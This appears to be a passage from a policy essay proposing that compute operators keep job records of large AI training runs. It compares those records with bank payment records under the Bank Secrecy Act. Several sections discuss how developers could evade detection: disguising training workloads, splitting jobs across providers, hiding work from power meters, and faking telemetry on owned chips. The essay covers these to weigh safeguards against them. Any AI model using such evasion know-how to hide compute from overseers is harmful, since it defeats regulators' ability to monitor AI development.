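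That may be reasonable for an export control, because a supplier has to decide whether it needs a license before anyone has used the chips. But the supplier's file would be little help to an investigator trying to learn whether a customer trained a particular model. The file would show who owned the customer when the chips were shipped, and perhaps how many chips the customer could use. The start and end times, utilization and amount of computation would be in the data center's billing and telemetry records, which part 762 was not designed to preserve.

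The rule applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover domestic computing, so an American developer that trains a model in Texas creates no record under it. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia also seems to fall outside the rule, although the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

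BIS could ask for more in individual cases, since it reviews each license application separately and can attach conditions. It could, for example, require a data center to keep job records for its Chinese customers. But a customer that wanted to hide a training run would try to avoid any arrangement that needed a license.

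## How a compute job differs from a payment

The export rule leaves no history of what anyone did with the chips. A job record would provide one, and it could take many fields from a payment record. But Ana's payment had a stated amount and a single date, and a second bank also recorded it. A compute operator would have to calculate the size of a job and follow it for weeks, and would usually be the only firm with a record of it.

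### A draft job record

Suppose an AI developer rents 16,000 accelerators from a cloud provider from January 4 to April 4, 2027, and trains a model on them. The table compares a draft record of this job with Bank A's record of Ana's transfer.

| Field | Payment record | Job record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ana's name and address | The developer's name, address and ultimate parent company |
| Identifier | Ana's account number | The developer's account number, and an identifier that every operator uses for the same developer |
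| Other party | Ben's bank, and Ben's details if Ana supplied them | None |
| Amount | $5,000 | 34.56 million accelerator-hours, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Basis of the amount | Not needed | Number and type of chips, rated speed, number format and average utilization |
| Time | June 10, 2022 | Opened January 4, updated monthly, closed April 4 |
| Place | The banks involved | The data center and the machines used |
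| Instructions | Any that came with the order | The reservation as the developer submitted it |
| Purpose | Only if the instructions mention it | The developer's statement and, separately, the provider's own assessment |

The provider already holds most of this information, but it would have to ask the developer about the number format and the purpose.

A single compute job is also harder to define than a single payment. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer can use the same accelerators for one large training run, several small ones or a finished model that serves users. The draft record therefore covers everything the developer runs during one rental. Its total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run within that rental. The developer could declare separate runs if it wanted the record to show them.

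### Calculating the amount

At a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilization, the developer's 90-day job (7,776,000 seconds) comes to

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result rises in direct proportion to utilization, which is the least certain of the four numbers.

| Average utilization | Total computation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
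| 40% | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 12.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Billing data alone would be enough to calculate only the last row, the most computation the rented chips could have done. That figure is above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order, although the actual job used only half that much. A rule therefore has to specify whether its threshold applies to the capacity a customer rents or the computation the customer performs.

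The word "utilization" can also mislead. The standard utilization reading on an Nvidia chip is the share of time the chip is doing any work, and it can be close to 100% while the chip runs well below its rated speed. If the provider put a 95% reading into the formula, the record would show about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the true amount.

Some of the more exact measurements are impractical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one detailed profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. That is too slow to use throughout a 90-day job, but a provider might run a lighter tool continuously and check it against short samples.

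The number format matters as much as utilization. With 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's rated speed, the same job at 40% utilization would come to about 10^26 FLOP. Some of the computation may also not contribute to the finished model, for example when a machine fails and the developer has to repeat several hours of training. The draft record therefore lists the basis of the amount.

### Keeping the record open

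Bank A can complete its record of Ana's payment on the day she makes it. The provider can't do that on January 4, because nobody yet knows how much computation the developer will use or whether the job will finish. It would have to build the record in stages:

1. It opens the record when the developer gets access, and enters the customer, the chips, the expected end date and the stated purpose.
2. It adds an entry at least once a month, and whenever the number of accelerators changes by more than, say, 10%. Each entry includes a running total.
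3. It closes the record when the developer gives up the accelerators, and enters the actual end date, average utilization and total computation.

If the developer added 4,000 accelerators after the first 30 days, the job would total about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A record based only on the original reservation, without updates, would be about 14% too low.

Running totals would also let the provider see when a job was approaching a threshold. At 40% utilization, 16,000 accelerators take about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the provider would have several monthly entries before the job crossed that threshold.

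Some developers rent the same cluster for years. If a retention period starts when a job ends, the records of their jobs would stay open and the period would not begin for years. A provider could avoid this by closing each record after a year and opening a new one that refers back to it.

### Checking a record that only one firm keeps

If Bank A changed its record of Ana's payment from $5,000 to $2,000, Bank C's copy would still show $5,000. But if a cloud provider recorded that a job used 1,600 accelerators instead of 16,000, no other firm would have a duty to keep the correct number. Examiners would have to check the provider's record against information that other people collected for other reasons.

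Payment records kept under the BSA are one source for checking an operator's job records. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the developer's bill would be about $69 million, and it would probably pay by wire. Both companies' banks would have to keep the payment orders for five years. An investigator who found $69 million in payments and a job record listing only a tenth of the chips would know that something was wrong. The comparison is less useful when the developer pays with cloud credits or buys computing as part of a larger deal.

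Chip inventories offer another check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would tell a central regulator which AI chips they have and where the chips are, and update the entry after each sale. Suppose the registry lists 20,000 accelerators at the provider's site, but the provider's job records account for only 16,000 during the 90 days. The other 4,000 could have performed another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. The provider may say that they were idle or broken, and the regulator can't tell from the registry whether that is true.

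An electricity meter could help here, and the utility has its own reason to measure accurately. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draw about 10 megawatts, so the developer's job would draw about 16. A provider that claimed to run only 1,600 chips would have trouble explaining its electricity bill. The same paper warns that the size of a load doesn't identify a building as an AI data center and that an owner can generate its own power. The first problem matters little when examiners already know which data center they are checking.

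A meter is much less useful for measuring how much computation a known set of chips performed. The energy that one operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared work a perfect power meter could miss. They expressed the answer as a share of the most work that the chips could do in the declared number format:

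- In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format.
- A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could hide at least 41%.
- If the inspector could also rerun the declared work under observed conditions, and the operator accepted other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

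If these percentages applied to the 16,000-chip job, 41% would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the declared job. The lowest percentage would still allow about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. These amounts are only illustrative because the chips are different and the percentages depend partly on how much work the operator declares. Rerunning the work would also require access to the developer's code and data, which a job record is meant to avoid.

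The developer's own report gives a further estimate. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or piece of text, that it processes. A developer that reported training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would imply

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is within 4% of the provider's figure. The agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a developer that knew the provider's figure could choose numbers to match. But those numbers would also have to be consistent with the bill, the chips and the electricity, and a false account is harder to maintain when it has to agree with several records held by different organizations.

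### Telling training from other work

A bank doesn't have to know the purpose of a payment, but most compute proposals depend on knowing the purpose of a large job, because they set their thresholds for training and either exclude inference (running a finished model) or treat it separately.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that cloud providers could probably recognize large training runs from data that many already collect. Such runs keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little to or from the internet. The research they cited sorted AI workloads among ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but it did not separate training from inference. The researchers had also run most of the sample jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware.

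Several 2026 studies addressed the question more directly. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including temperature, power and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, so they didn't have to trust the chip's software.

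*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for a regular rise and fall in the power use of a whole simulated data center. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different, so the method needed no examples of training.

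| Study | Where the test took place | Result for ordinary training | Result for the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Machines with up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated data center | At least 96% detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs over a day |
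| Kimpson | One chip | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected | At least 99.9% detected |

The results for ordinary training are good, but none of the studies tested a real cluster of thousands of chips. A data center meter detects training by its regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can register as training.

When training is rare, even a small error rate can make most flags wrong. Rahman and Tajdari wrongly identified about 3% of other work as training. At the study's error rates, a provider running 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, would correctly flag about 99 training jobs and wrongly flag about 300 others, so three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. Kimpson's monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate monitors on 16,000 chips would raise about 1,800 an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Providers would do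 better to select the largest rentals first and classify only those.

However, disguising a job requires more computing time. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, the developer's 90-day job would take more than nine months on the same chips. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that often evaded the data center meter required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. A developer that disguised its work would therefore run up a larger bill and leave a larger job record, even if the record gave the wrong purpose.

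Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to hide a customer's code, data and model even from the company that owns the machine. The provider would still know who rented the chips, how many and for how long, and could measure their power use from outside, so the draft job record would lose little.

The same technology could also let a customer prove a fact about its job without revealing anything else. For example, a chip might confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than on auditing finished models.

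The purpose field should record the developer's statement and the provider's classification separately. If the two disagree, the provider can ask the developer to explain and add the reply to the record. The provider should also record which version of its classification software it used, because training methods change and software that worked in 2026 may make different mistakes in 2028.

### Splitting a job among operators

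The BSA makes structuring a crime, which means splitting up transactions in order to avoid a reporting requirement, even if the money is legal. Ana breaks the law if she divides $15,000 of her savings into two $7,500 cash deposits to avoid a currency transaction report, but a shopkeeper who deposits $7,500 every day because that is what the shop takes in does not.

A compute rule should include the same test of purpose. Developers split work among several cloud providers to get better prices, find enough chips or protect themselves against outages, and a rule against all splitting would penalize them too.

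But the ban doesn't help officials find the split deposits. If Ana makes her two deposits at different banks, neither bank receives more than $10,000, so neither has to file a currency report. One of them might notice something odd and file a suspicious activity report, or an investigator might find both deposits later. A compute rule that relied on each operator's own total would have the same weakness.

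Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP at three operators, and each operator records its own jobs. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^26, but the developer stays below the threshold at each operator. To find the total, someone has to know that the three customers are the same. One operator might record the name of the parent company, another the name of a subsidiary, and the third a slightly different version of the name. The account numbers would differ even if the names matched.

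This is why the draft record has an identifier that every operator uses. It could be the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies already use in financial markets. The record would also need the parent company's code, or a developer could get around the system by creating a new subsidiary for each rental. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have collected company names and owners but no identifier of this kind.

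*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a system in which providers verify their customers and report large jobs to a central body. The reports could identify customers by codes instead of legal names, so the body could add up each customer's computation and ask for a name only if the total crossed the threshold. This would protect customers better than sending every name to the government, but it would still turn a recordkeeping duty into a reporting duty for large jobs.

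For the conclusion in their paper's title, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that all of them verify customers, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They don't claim that their method would stop a very patient developer, and would count it as a success if it forced such a developer to take three years or more. They argued through possible cases rather than testing the system with real providers. In 2026, no law requires the customer checks or shared reports that the system needs.

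Heim and colleagues give another reason to think splitting is difficult. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computation as the last. If officials set the threshold just above the computation used to train current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to train the next generation without crossing it at any of them. Finding that many providers with enough chips would be hard, and doing so secretly would be harder.

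Better methods of training across distant sites weaken this argument. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods need much less communication between sites, and that officials would struggle to detect a divided job unless providers shared information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade if the methods keep improving.

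These examples strengthen the case for a shared identifier, because adding up a customer's accelerator-hours doesn't depend on how the sites communicate, while looking for unusual network traffic does. They don't show that a developer could secretly train one of the largest models across ten providers, since those models have far more than 10 billion parameters.

The total would still be only a reason to ask questions, because the developer in the example may have trained three unrelated models, each well below the threshold. The developer's explanation and the dates, chips and stated purposes in the three records would help an investigator decide whether it did.

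### Developers that run their own clusters

If the developer in the example owned its 16,000 accelerators, it would keep the record on itself, and an examiner would have no rental payment to compare with that record. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this weakens the case for relying on operators, and suggested direct inspections and whistleblower protections. They also saw a parallel with corporations that own banks.

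Telemetry is also less reliable when the operator owns the chips, because the owner controls both the chips and the software that reads them. A customer who rents chips normally can't change the provider's monitoring system. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an owner could make up readings or replay old ones. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Saleh K. adds that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust. The study tested whether calculations with known timing could reveal how busy a chip was, even if neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted. The calculations did reveal useful patterns of activity, but Saleh K. presents them as a supplement to other safeguards.

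Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work against an owner only if the hardware prevented tampering with the readings. An inspector could instead install an external probe, but this would require physical access and probably a continuing presence at the site.

Kimpson's method uses a probe to compare a chip's current with recordings of permitted work, so an inspector would still have to supervise both the probe and the recordings. In one test, including a small amount of training in the recordings made the monitor miss hidden training, with no false alarms to reveal the problem.

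Examiners should rely more on outside evidence for in-house clusters than for rented ones. They could compare the developer's job records with the seller's list of delivered chips and the utility's electricity bills. The list and the bills would not show what a job was for, but together they would make it difficult for the developer to leave a large cluster out of its records.

### FinCEN's wallet and mixing proposals

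FinCEN faced a similar problem with people who hold their own cryptocurrency in self-hosted wallets, which are software or devices that store the codes needed to spend it. Two people with these wallets can pay each other without going through a bank or exchange. FinCEN proposed requiring financial firms that handle payments to or from self-hosted wallets to keep records about the people who use them.

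FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (December 2020) covered transactions between a customer of a bank or money services business and a self-hosted wallet or some wallets at foreign firms. According to The Block, it would have required the bank or business to verify its customer's identity and keep a record if a transaction exceeded $3,000, and to file a report if the amount exceeded $10,000 in 24 hours. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) would have required reports on mixing that involved a foreign jurisdiction. Mixing hides where cryptocurrency came from or went, for example by pooling many people's funds.

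| Question | 2020 wallet proposal | 2023 mixing proposal | In-house job record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record? | The bank or money services business | Banks and other financial firms | The developer |
| What does one record cover? | One transaction | One transaction | One job |
| What triggers it? | More than $3,000 to or from a covered wallet | Foreign-linked mixing of any amount | A job above a set number of accelerators |
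| What does it contain? | The transaction, the customer and the other party | The amount, mixer, wallet addresses, IP addresses and a description of the activity | The fields in the draft, without a customer |
| How long does the firm keep it? | Five years, under the general BSA rule | The same | Five years, or ten for the largest training runs |
| Who may read it? | FinCEN for reports; examiners and investigators for records | The same | Examiners, and investigators who use legal process |

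FinCEN presented the wallet proposal as a way to close gaps in the anti-money-laundering rules. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the record of names required by the Travel Rule ends when money leaves the last regulated firm. If Ben had received Ana's money in a self-hosted wallet, her bank might not have known who he was.

Opponents objected to making a firm collect details about someone who isn't its customer. According to National Law Review (2026), the other party to these transactions is often a private individual with no relationship to the firm. Coin Center complained of a double standard for cryptocurrency. Banks let customers withdraw $4,000 in cash without naming the person who will receive it.

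A more specific fault of the mixing proposal was its broad definition of mixing, which included using a wallet only once and exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. People may do either for privacy or convenience. The proposal also set no minimum amount. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, warned that firms would have to report large numbers of transactions that nobody found suspicious.

FinCEN announced on October 5, 2026, that it was withdrawing both proposals. (Ostroff, a law firm commentator, had reported that the Treasury withdrew the wallet proposal in August 2024, but FinCEN's notice ending the rulemaking came in 2026.) FinCEN accepted that the mixing rule could have "a chilling effect on legitimate activity" and would burden financial firms. But it still believes that criminals use mixers to obstruct investigations, and says it will keep watching them. Since deregulation was also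 a motive, the withdrawals are weak evidence that such records would have been useless.

Rules for in-house clusters could follow the wallet proposal and put a duty on firms that still do business with the owner. A chip seller could record who bought 16,000 accelerators and where it delivered them. But the seller would learn nothing about the jobs later run on them, whereas a bank would have made a new record each time its customer sent money to a wallet or received money from one.

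Payments and compute jobs also differ in what information investigators lack. Many cryptocurrencies have a public ledger of every transfer, so investigators can often see a payment without knowing who owns the wallets. With an in-house cluster, they usually know the owner but can't see the jobs, so a rule modeled on the wallet proposal would mainly collect information they already have.

Privacy is a weaker objection to keeping records of large clusters than to keeping records of payments. FinCEN's proposal would have affected private individuals with a few thousand dollars, while anyone who runs 16,000 accelerators is almost certainly a company or a government. Congress can directly require such a company to keep records, without going through its suppliers. This argument holds only if the threshold is high enough to exclude universities and small startups.

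The objections to the mixing proposal apply more directly to computing. Customers use confidential computing to protect medical data and trade secrets, and they divide work among clouds for ordinary business reasons. A compute rule that treated either practice as suspicious in itself would repeat the mistake in FinCEN's definition. A better rule would set a minimum job size and require the same record for every job above it, whatever technology the customer uses.
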